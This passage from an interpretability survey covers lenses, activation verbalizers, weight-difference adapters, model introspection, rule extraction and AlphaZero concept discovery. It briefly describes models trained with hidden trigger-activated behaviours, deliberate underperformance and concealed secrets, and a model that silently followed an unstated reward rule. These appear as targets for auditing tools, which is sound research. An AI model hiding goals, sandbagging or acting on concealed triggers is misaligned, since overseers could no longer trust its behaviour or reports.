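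The lens can name only concepts that have their own token, and Qwen's vocabulary also showed how this limits what it can detect. Many Chinese phrases are single tokens in Qwen. After ambiguous lines such as "the drummer boy marched in line," the readout contained Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean", followed at later layers by words such as "song" or "poem". Preliminary tests suggested that the representations behind these phrases help the model identify the kind of text in its input. An English-centred model might do the same, but the lens would miss it if no single token expressed the idea.

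The lens may show a concept made of several tokens in pieces. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to put the two together. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to construct lens vectors for whole phrases, but they expect that others can improve on these. They can't interpret some readouts and don't know whether the cause is noise or an unfamiliar concept. They also don't know whether the first third of the network lacks such content or whether the lens can't read it there.

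### Comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists largely of specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously. A few pieces of information at a time enter a shared workspace that all these processes can read from. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with this theory, which they helped to develop. They see close parallels in the J-space's limited size, its connections with many other parts of the network, and the range of tasks that can use its contents.

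They also list differences between the brain and a transformer. Signals in the brain travel in loops that can keep a thought active, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. However, a long series of layers may serve some of the same purpose, and the model can also read back what it has written. The theory also predicts brain cells that specialise in the workspace, but the J-space shares its neurons with everything else in the model.

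Entry into the brain's workspace is also sudden and all-or-nothing. When Dehaene and Naccache wrote their first draft, nobody had shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two countries' input vectors in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations changed gradually as the mixture shifted from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply. This measurement doesn't require the lens, so it is independent evidence that processing changes around the layer where the lens's readouts become meaningful.

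The J-space's capacity depends on what one counts. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, but many of the vectors concern the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the readout at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the model read a list of animals, the readout soon contained nearly all of them, including ones the model hadn't reached yet, so the model was apparently representing the category rather than remembering the list.

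Another experiment followed a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was asked either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one. The model seems to need an early representation of the word to avoid saying it.

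Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest, which they think the paper strongly supports, is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it and how it affects other processes. Butlin and colleagues see signs of this but aren't convinced, partly because nobody knows what causes a representation to enter the J-space. The strongest claim adds the separate specialised processes of the original theory, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no clear evidence for these.

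These findings don't settle whether a language model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something just means having it in the workspace, so they think the findings point to some degree of consciousness, though they stress that Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from research on their internal mechanisms, but they remain highly uncertain because information might be available for report and reasoning without being experienced.

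### How explicit the J-space is

The J-space consists of activations that the model computes for one prompt, and it doesn't include information about where a concept came from or how reliable it is. It therefore isn't a separate record in Gao and colleagues' sense. A researcher could save the readouts in a file, but the model wouldn't use that file.

The lens does much better on ease of extraction. Anyone with access to the activations and the average Jacobian can get a list of words with one extra multiplication per layer, without labelled examples or a dictionary to train. But the list doesn't show how the words relate, so if "dogs", "cats" and "chase" are all active, a reader can't tell which animal is doing the chasing. The model may represent such relations in a way that the lens doesn't capture. Methods that train a model to describe activations in whole sentences can express these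 relations, but they take more work and their descriptions may contain invented details.

The experiments provide the most new evidence about one criterion, availability to other processes. Many parts of the network can use a single representation of some concepts, such as countries. The evidence that this is true of number words is poor, so availability has to be tested concept by concept. In two-hop questions, "spider" also serves as something close to a premise, which meets one of Cummins's two conditions for knowledge. The other condition involves revision, and the swaps don't show that the model meets it because the researchers made the revision themselves.

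J-space content also meets the criterion of verbal report better than other activations do, though largely because Gurnee and colleagues defined J-space that way. The model's reports about an added concept are stronger evidence, since it named the concept only when the question called for it. But being able to name "lightning" doesn't mean the model can explain how the word affected an answer.

All of this applies only to information that the prompt brings into the activations. If a model has stored a fact but the prompt doesn't retrieve it, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with one biography per person, a lens can't read it from the activations.

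## Translating internal states into sentences

The Jacobian lens can list the words that are active in a model but can't show how they relate to one another. Sentences can express those relations, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations, or changes to weights, in English. Some of these descriptions have led researchers to facts they later confirmed. Others were fluent but false, because the model writing the description has knowledge of its own and may also be able to work out what text the other model was reading.

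### A log of thoughts

The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the goal thought logging. A thought log would record what an AI system believes, wants and considers as it works. For a chess program, part of it might look like this:

- Goal: win the game.
- Judgement, held with 80% confidence: moving the queen to f8 wins.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
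- Action: queen to f8.

Most sentences that describe a system's internal states combine a proposition, which can be true or false, with an attitude towards it, such as believing it or wanting it. A list of active concepts contains neither. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the proposition without the attitude isn't enough either, because a system that believes a bank often refuses loans to a group of people is very different from one that has this as its goal.

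No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, because a system that believes Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that Paris is the capital of France or it is raining, and endlessly many other statements that follow from the first. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, which in a neural network would be in the activations. This would leave out facts that the weights store but the prompt doesn't activate. He also defines attitudes loosely enough that a thermostat can have a goal, so researchers can work on the project without first deciding whether AI systems have minds.

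Chalmers finds that each existing method supplies only part of a log. Causal tracing and most probes handle one proposition at a time, which a researcher must choose in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody expected, but these are mostly concepts rather than propositions. Feng and colleagues came closer in 2024 with probes that identify names and countries and then match them to form propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method still works only for the kinds of fact they designed it for. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it can be an inaccurate or incomplete account of what happens inside the model.

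He also notes that theories of mental content mostly rely on two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents, namely its usual causes and its effects. A method that translates activations into text usually learns from evidence about causes, and researchers need interventions to study the effects.

### Asking questions about an activation

The simplest way to get words out of an activation is to insert it into a different prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced a general version of this in 2024 under the name Patchscopes. The model whose activations they read is the target, and the model that puts them into words is the decoder. With the Eiffel Tower as an example, the method could work as follows:

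1. Run the target on a text that ends in "the Eiffel Tower" and save the vector at the last token after some layer.
2. Give the decoder a prompt with a placeholder, such as "x is in the city of".
3. While the decoder processes the placeholder, replace its vector with the saved one.
4. Let the decoder continue the text and see whether it writes "Paris".

This takes no training if the decoder is a copy of the target. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced the same year, trains the decoder to answer questions about the vectors. The training data comes from conversations in which the assistant was instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The researchers insert activations from these conversations into the decoder and train it to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answers because they know the instructions.

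In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider mixture of about a million examples. They kept the LatentQA conversations and added seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained each decoder to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

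Their method adds the saved vector *v* to the decoder's own vector *h* at the placeholder, after giving it the same length as *h*:

*h*_new = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. A saved vector of (0, 10) shrinks to (0, 5) to match that length, and adding it to *h* gives (3, 9). Without this scaling, vectors from different layers could be far too large or too small for the decoder to use.

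The oracles did better with more varied training data in ten of twelve comparisons. They also competed well with older tools at revealing information that researchers had trained models to conceal. A harder test, PersonaQA, used facts that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, saved activations from the prompt "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle about the person's favourite food and other details. With three open models, the oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered correctly 35% of the time.

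These scores may be low because the activations contained little relevant information. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Like Allen-Zhu and Li's models, they seem to have stored facts in a form they could use to answer only some kinds of questions.

Users can't easily tell an oracle's good answers from its bad ones. The oracle often guesses wrong, and because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty, it usually answers anyway. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in both the conversation data and the token-prediction task. It recommends using better conversations and text written by the target itself, taking activations from several layers at once, and inserting them more strongly. But it expects the largest gains to come from a better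 task that needs no labels.

### Autoencoders with sentences in the middle

An oracle answers only the questions people think to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that needs no questions. It is an autoencoder that encodes each activation as a passage of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a list of feature strengths. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. Another copy, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from the description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared error of the reconstructed activation.

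In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to good reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction by comparing its average error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives an error of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

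A description can produce a low error without being true or even readable. The two models could develop a code that only they could read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers avoided this by first training both models on summaries of the preceding text that Claude had written. This training alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then checked for a code by rewording the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

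The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture information that the target model uses. Given a line of verse that ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. This changed the rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house", though some of the new lines were odd.

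The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited descriptions to suggest that even numbers would be penalized. The resulting change to a single activation made the model choose odd numbers more often than a random change did. The edit changed what the model took the rule to be, which is closer to a line in Chalmers's log, and didn't mention which number to choose. However, the underlying behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the software.

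Another case shows the benefit of not having to ask a question. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began, often before the message contained any plausible clue to it. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the data.

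The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but the most important claims are about what the model is thinking, and the error rate for those is unknown.

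When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into question-answering oracles, these oracles did better than one without any earlier training on activations. But a simpler model that had only learned to reproduce the tokens before an activation was often as good, and took less compute to train. The autoencoders also need about 500 tokens for each description, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and a continuous log of a long task would be much longer than the task itself.

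A high reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is informative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it, and cites results from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies one book, but a reader may learn very little about the book from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same objection in its title.

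### Describing a change to the weights

Activations contain only what a particular prompt brings up. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted to describe what a model has learned in general, so in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* they started from changes to the weights. They made 4,760 altered copies of an ordinary model, each with its own topic, such as basketball. A copy brought up its topic only if the user's message began with a code whose first three digits were correct, and otherwise behaved normally.

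They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of the copies. With the adapter attached, each copy had to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. The researchers tested the adapter on the other 100 copies, whose topics it had never encountered. In a separate experiment, each copy had learned from 100 news stories about one event, and an adapter had to make it state the headline, which none of the stories contained. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average grades were:

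| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the copy directly, without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Asking a copy 20 varied questions without the code earned a grade of 1.38 for the hidden topic, little better than asking it directly. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code, so it hadn't merely learned to recognise codes. But each adapter was useless for the other task, which suggests that each had learned to report one kind of change rather than to describe changes in general.

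Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. On five models, it got none of the 100 test codes right. They compare the problem to a program that returns "yes" if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes returns "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may be extremely hard. The network's knowledge of its code may be similar, since it can recognise the code in a message but cannot produce it. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a network can use a fact in only one direction.

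Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got much broader results with larger models and more varied training. They used eight kinds of behaviour, including harmful role-play and odd habits such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They also added a training stage that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. Model size made the biggest difference. On new behaviours of familiar kinds, the share of accurate reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

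The adapter works less well for behaviour that was in the original model before its training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours, which the model reported in 22% and 26% of answers when they were new, but in only 8% and 10% when they had been there from the start. False alarms are also common. In one test, two models that deliberately performed badly on some tasks described such behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, but models that did not do this also described it in 15.8% of theirs. A single report is therefore weak evidence, although the difference in rates is useful over many answers.

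The altered model answers the question itself, with the adapter attached, so it does much of the processing. The adapter doesn't translate a weight file the way a person might translate a document. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter interprets the weights or the activations that those weights produce.

### Models that describe their own training

Sometimes a model can put what it has learned into words without a decoder or an adapter. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model on distances between well-known cities and a city with a made-up label. No training example identified the city. Someone with a map could find it from examples like these:

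| Known city | Approximate distance to the unnamed city |
|---|---|
| London | 340 km |
| Berlin | 880 km |
| Madrid | 1,050 km |

Circles drawn around the three known cities, each with a radius equal to that city's distance from the unnamed one, meet at Paris. The model had no map, no space to write out its working, and no distances in the test prompts, but it could still state that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it. The information was spread over many examples, none of which was enough on its own. Other tasks gave similar results. For example, a model that saw individual coin tosses could then report whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, though, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

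Betley and colleagues (2025) found something similar for behaviour in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices or insecure code, without describing what the examples had in common. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking, or their code as insecure. Some could tell that one of their behaviours had a hidden trigger, but by default they couldn't state the trigger, which is consistent with Goel and colleagues' failure to extract codes.

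It isn't clear whether these models examine themselves. Training on risky choices might make a model act like a bold character in general, which would include describing itself as bold. That description would be accurate, but the model wouldn't have reached it by examining itself. Either way, unaided reports fail when the behaviour is well hidden, as with the copies that had secret topics, which received a grade of 1.21.

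Changing a model's activations tests introspection more directly, because researchers know exactly what they put in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added a concept's vector to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the later J-space tests, which used a different kind of vector.

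A model may also have an advantage in explaining itself. In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain features and predict the effects of interventions, and found that a model explained its own computations better than a different model did. This suggests that the model had some information that an outsider lacks, though it needed training to use it.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

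Suppose a decoder receives an activation from a target that has just read "the Eiffel Tower", and the decoder correctly answers "Paris". The target may have retrieved "Paris" from its weights. Or the activation may contain only the words "Eiffel Tower", in which case the decoder has supplied the city from its own knowledge. The answer would then reveal nothing about the target that a person couldn't learn by reading the prompt.

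Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this possibility on six kinds of question that earlier work had used, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete. They compared two decoders with the same model reading the target's prompt and seeing no activations at all. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
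|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Decoder trained on LatentQA data | 64% | 61% |
| Model that reads only the prompt | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst even though it made a separate attempt for each layer of the decoder and needed only one to be correct. Access to the activations gave neither method an advantage overall, so good scores on these questions are not evidence that a decoder reads the target's knowledge.

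They then showed that a decoder could be recovering the prompt. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from activations and gave only this reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstruction used activations from every token, the copy matched or beat the trained decoder on four of the six kinds of question. This shows that decoders could get most of their scores by recovering the prompt, though it doesn't prove that they do.

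To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues created the original PersonaQA, whose format Karvonen and colleagues later copied. They taught the target facts about invented people and left the decoder as it was. In one version, the details fitted the names, so someone with a Brazilian name might come from Brazil. In another, they shuffled the details among the people. In a version they called Fantasy, the names and details were both made up. For Llama, the results were:

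| Version | Country, from activations | Country, from the prompt only | Favourite music, from activations | Favourite music, from the prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the names | 72% | 36% | 33% | 9% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder's apparent success disappears when the details can't be inferred from the name. When it read activations from a target model that had learned the shuffled details, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones. The answers reflected the decoder's own associations with that kind of name rather than what the target had learned.

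The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with the roles reversed, in which Li and colleagues trained the decoder on the Fantasy facts and gave it activations from a target that had never learned them. A decoder that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero, but the LatentQA decoder scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the detail. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of possibilities, but that list could also only have come from the decoder.

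Their negative results could also have arisen because the target retrieved few of the facts when it processed a name, leaving little for any decoder to read. In a later version of the Fantasy test, even a probe trained directly on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. A decoder would also have had to produce made-up names for foods and sports that it had never seen. The zeros therefore show that these decoders failed to report what the target had learned, but not that every decoder ignores the activations.

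A better test gives the same text to different target models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with copies of a model, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. With the same prompt, a single verbalizer trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each of three copies with different secrets. Neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the differences, so they must have come from the copies' activations.

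Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, removed the shared text differently, by subtracting the original model's activations from those of the altered copy. They then had the verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most copies, and further training on such differences improved the results for new copies. Goel and colleagues' experiment has a similar advantage because every copy received the same question and only the weights differed.

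Descriptions can also help when the information is already in the text but hard to extract. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by people with nine native languages. When Qwen3-8B had to identify an attribute such as the writer's native language, it was usually more accurate with descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than with the text. This was true for almost all of 32 wordings of the question. By Kirsh's measure, the descriptions made the information more explicit for Qwen. A more capable reader might have got just as much from the essays, and the verbalizer may have drawn some of the conclusions itself.

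These experiments show that some descriptions depend on the target, but a description that names the right secret word might still surround it with invented details. To check one sentence, a researcher can change it, convert both versions back into activations and see whether the target's behaviour changes as the sentence predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the rhyme and the reward, but most sentences in most descriptions have not been tested this way.

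## Moving knowledge out of the network

Probes, lenses and verbalizers all read the activations of a running network, so they are useless to someone who doesn't have the network. Yet an engineer might want to replace a network with a short program that anyone can check, and a chess player might want to learn what a chess program has learned. Researchers have tried four main ways of putting knowledge into a form that works without the original network:

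| Route | Starting point | Result | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a rule | The network's answers, and sometimes its activations | An automaton or a program | Programs and people |
| Build a knowledge base | A language model's written answers | Millions of triples | Programs and people |
| Teach people | Activations and chosen actions | Worked examples | Human experts |
| Separate the knowledge from the start | A new design for the network | Named concepts or an external store of facts | People, programs and the network itself |

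### From a network to an automaton

By the 1990s, researchers were extracting rules from recurrent neural networks. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running list of numbers, called the state. The researchers wanted to replace the network with a finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs only two states:

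| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accept the string if it ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | Yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | No |

In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the network's state into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as one state of the automaton. With two intervals per number, 8 numbers give 256 combinations and 50 give more than a quadrillion.

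Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided this by building the automaton from the network's answers. They used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which relies on two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if it doesn't, asks for a counterexample. For a network that has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s, the extraction would go as follows:

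1. The algorithm runs the network on the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts the first two and rejects "1", so the automaton needs at least two states.
2. It adds each symbol to "1". The network rejects "10" and accepts "11", so a 0 leaves the second state unchanged and a 1 leads back to the first.
3. It proposes the automaton in the table.
4. The equivalence query finds no counterexample, and the extraction ends.

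Now suppose that no training string had more than three 1s, and that the network learned to accept strings with zero or two 1s and reject all others. The first three steps would give the same results, but the proposed automaton would accept "1111" and the network would reject it. The algorithm would use this counterexample to find an automaton with four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more 1s. The researchers would then know that the network had learned the wrong rule, even if it had made no mistakes on its training data.

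Equivalence queries are the hard part, because nobody can test infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second, rougher description of the network, which sorts the network's states into groups, starting with a single group. The method looks for conflicts between this description and the proposed automaton, then runs the network to see which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, the method splits a group in two. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but the absence of further conflicts doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network.

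The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven small languages in a standard set, taking under two seconds per language. The researchers also trained networks on random languages whose automata need ten states. These networks had up to 500 numbers in each layer's state, and the extracted automata agreed with them on at least 99.8% of sampled strings on average, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles's method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

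A failed extraction can also be informative. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The extraction method soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds the method had still not produced a usable automaton, and its last attempt had 134 states and classified the training strings almost at random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

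The form of the output also limits what a method can extract. A finite automaton can't check whether brackets balance at every depth of nesting, because each extra level needs more states. When the researchers tried this task, each counterexample added one more level to the automaton, which had reached eight when they stopped. Even if a network had learned the general rule, this method would turn it into a list of cases. An automaton also leaves out the network's confidence, and its states have no names, so someone still has to look at the table and recognise that one state means "even".

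### From a network to a program

A program can express a general rule more compactly than an automaton can. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which turns a recurrent network into Python code by examining its internal states. It works in four steps:

1. Train the smallest recurrent network that performs the task perfectly on test data.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it does.
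3. Replace its continuous states with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the shortest formulas that reproduce its steps, and insert them into a Python template.

The third step works because the states of these networks often form a regular pattern. For example, if a state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5. Each value is therefore 1.5 times an integer, plus 0.2, and the program can store the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5 instead.

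If the task is to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, the states might form two clusters. Labelling them 0 and 1 gives this table:

| Current state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shortest formula for the last column is the exclusive-or of the other two. The resulting program would need only one line inside a loop, and it would work for strings of any length.

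MIPS solved this task and 31 others in a set of 62, producing a program with 100% accuracy for each. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw example inputs and outputs but no network, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures were all failures to extract what a network had learned. In some cases, noisy states put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fit it. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network seemed to use continuous quantities that don't reduce to whole numbers.

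One of the successful programs adds two binary numbers. The network's states had formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, one for the output digit and one for the digit carried to the next column. The researchers then used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, which no amount of testing could establish for a network. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still make a mistake on numbers nobody has tested.

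Writing knowledge as code doesn't always make it easy to read. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them. Without the simplification step, the code did the same job but was full of constants such as 198, 472 and 483, which were accidents of training. Both versions are explicit in the sense that people can read and edit them, but by Kirsh's measure the first is far more explicit to a person, who can see at a glance what it does.

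The networks were also tiny. The largest had 81 numbers in its state, and 16 tasks needed only one number. When the states represent bits, MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four, so this search can't scale without changes. Michaud and colleagues left transformers to future work. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) addresses attention, one component of transformers, but these methods are still far from turning a whole language model into a readable program.

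Extraction has had some success in physics. Gao and colleagues, who define explicit knowledge as a separate record, cite earlier work that recovered force laws from networks and rediscovered orbital mechanics from solar system data. The designers of the force-law networks built strong assumptions into them, which makes a simple formula easier to find. Gao and colleagues found no general, validated method for extracting knowledge from the large pretrained models that now make predictions from tables and time series.

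A rule extracted from a network can be tested against the network or against the world. An automaton that accepted "25.net" would match the email network but be wrong about email addresses. An automaton meant to replace the network should correct this mistake, but one meant to describe the network should keep it. A third test is whether the rule still holds when someone intervenes on the system, since a formula can predict a system accurately under normal conditions without predicting what would happen after a change.

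### A knowledge base from a language model

Researchers can get facts from a language model by asking it questions. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues used cloze queries, which are sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of France is ___". Someone has to choose each question in advance, and the model's answer depends on the wording. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because a better-worded question might get the right one.

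GPTKB, first described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), lets the model's answers determine the next questions. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) explains the procedure:

1. Choose one starting subject. The first run used the American engineer Vannevar Bush.
2. Ask the language model for triples about the subject.
3. Have the model pick out the named entities in its answers. If one triple is "Vannevar Bush, employer, MIT", then MIT is a new entity.
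4. Make each new entity a subject and repeat.
5. Consolidate the results into one knowledge base.

The number of subjects can grow quickly. If every entity led to five new ones, the tenth round alone would add nearly ten million. The researchers stopped the first run, which used GPT-4o-mini, at a depth of ten. By then it had collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours, for $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the larger GPT-4.1 and collected 100 million triples for $14,000.

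Anyone can browse GPTKB by following links or search it with SPARQL. With SPARQL, a program can reverse or join facts even when the model can't, but only if the model's output includes each fact in at least one direction.

A knowledge base can confuse different things that share a name, or store one thing under several names. If it confuses Paris in France with Paris in Texas, it will give wrong answers to queries that combine triples, even if every triple was correct when the model wrote it. The first GPTKB had 567,000 relations, which suggests that it often had several names for one relation, such as "birthplace" and "born in". *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) addresses these problems while building the knowledge base, and lets users inspect how names were matched to entities. It contains 38.4 million triples, 1.6 million entities and 207,600 relations. Its smaller size doesn't necessarily mean that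 it holds less knowledge, because merging duplicates also reduces the count.

Another reason size is a poor measure of quality is that GPTKB records a model's outputs, including its mistakes. If a model wrongly gives Warrington as the place where Alan Turing died, the triple will look the same as a correct one. Each triple also gives one answer where the model would spread its probability over several, and it can't cite the text the model learned the fact from. Gao and colleagues would want each record to give its source and status, and for most GPTKB triples the accurate entry would be that a language model generated the triple.

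*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* describes the results as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because better prompts might produce more. Only the correct triples count towards this bound, since false ones aren't knowledge. If a company withdraws a closed model, nobody can repeat the work, although the knowledge base would then be a useful archive of the model's outputs.

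GPTKB can't include anything a model doesn't output when queried. It would miss facts like those in the model Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person, which could recite each biography but couldn't answer questions about it. Triples also can't hold the ability to translate a sentence or write a sonnet. These are skills, which people may learn better from examples than from a list of facts.

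### Teaching chess grandmasters

Chess programs have played better than people for decades, so they may have learned things that people haven't. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network, although it had not been trained on human games.

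Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed on the best move, because the stronger version might have learned something there that the weaker one hadn't. In each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred continuation with worse ones from its search. They then looked for a direction, *v*, along which the activations were higher throughout the preferred continuation:

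minimise ‖*v*‖₁ so that *v* · *z*⁺_t ≥ *v* · *z*⁻_t at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺_t and *z*⁻_t are the activations after *t* moves in the better and worse continuations. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, favours a direction that uses few neurons. The search also needs some minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

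This produced many candidates, most of them useless for teaching. The researchers removed them in two stages:

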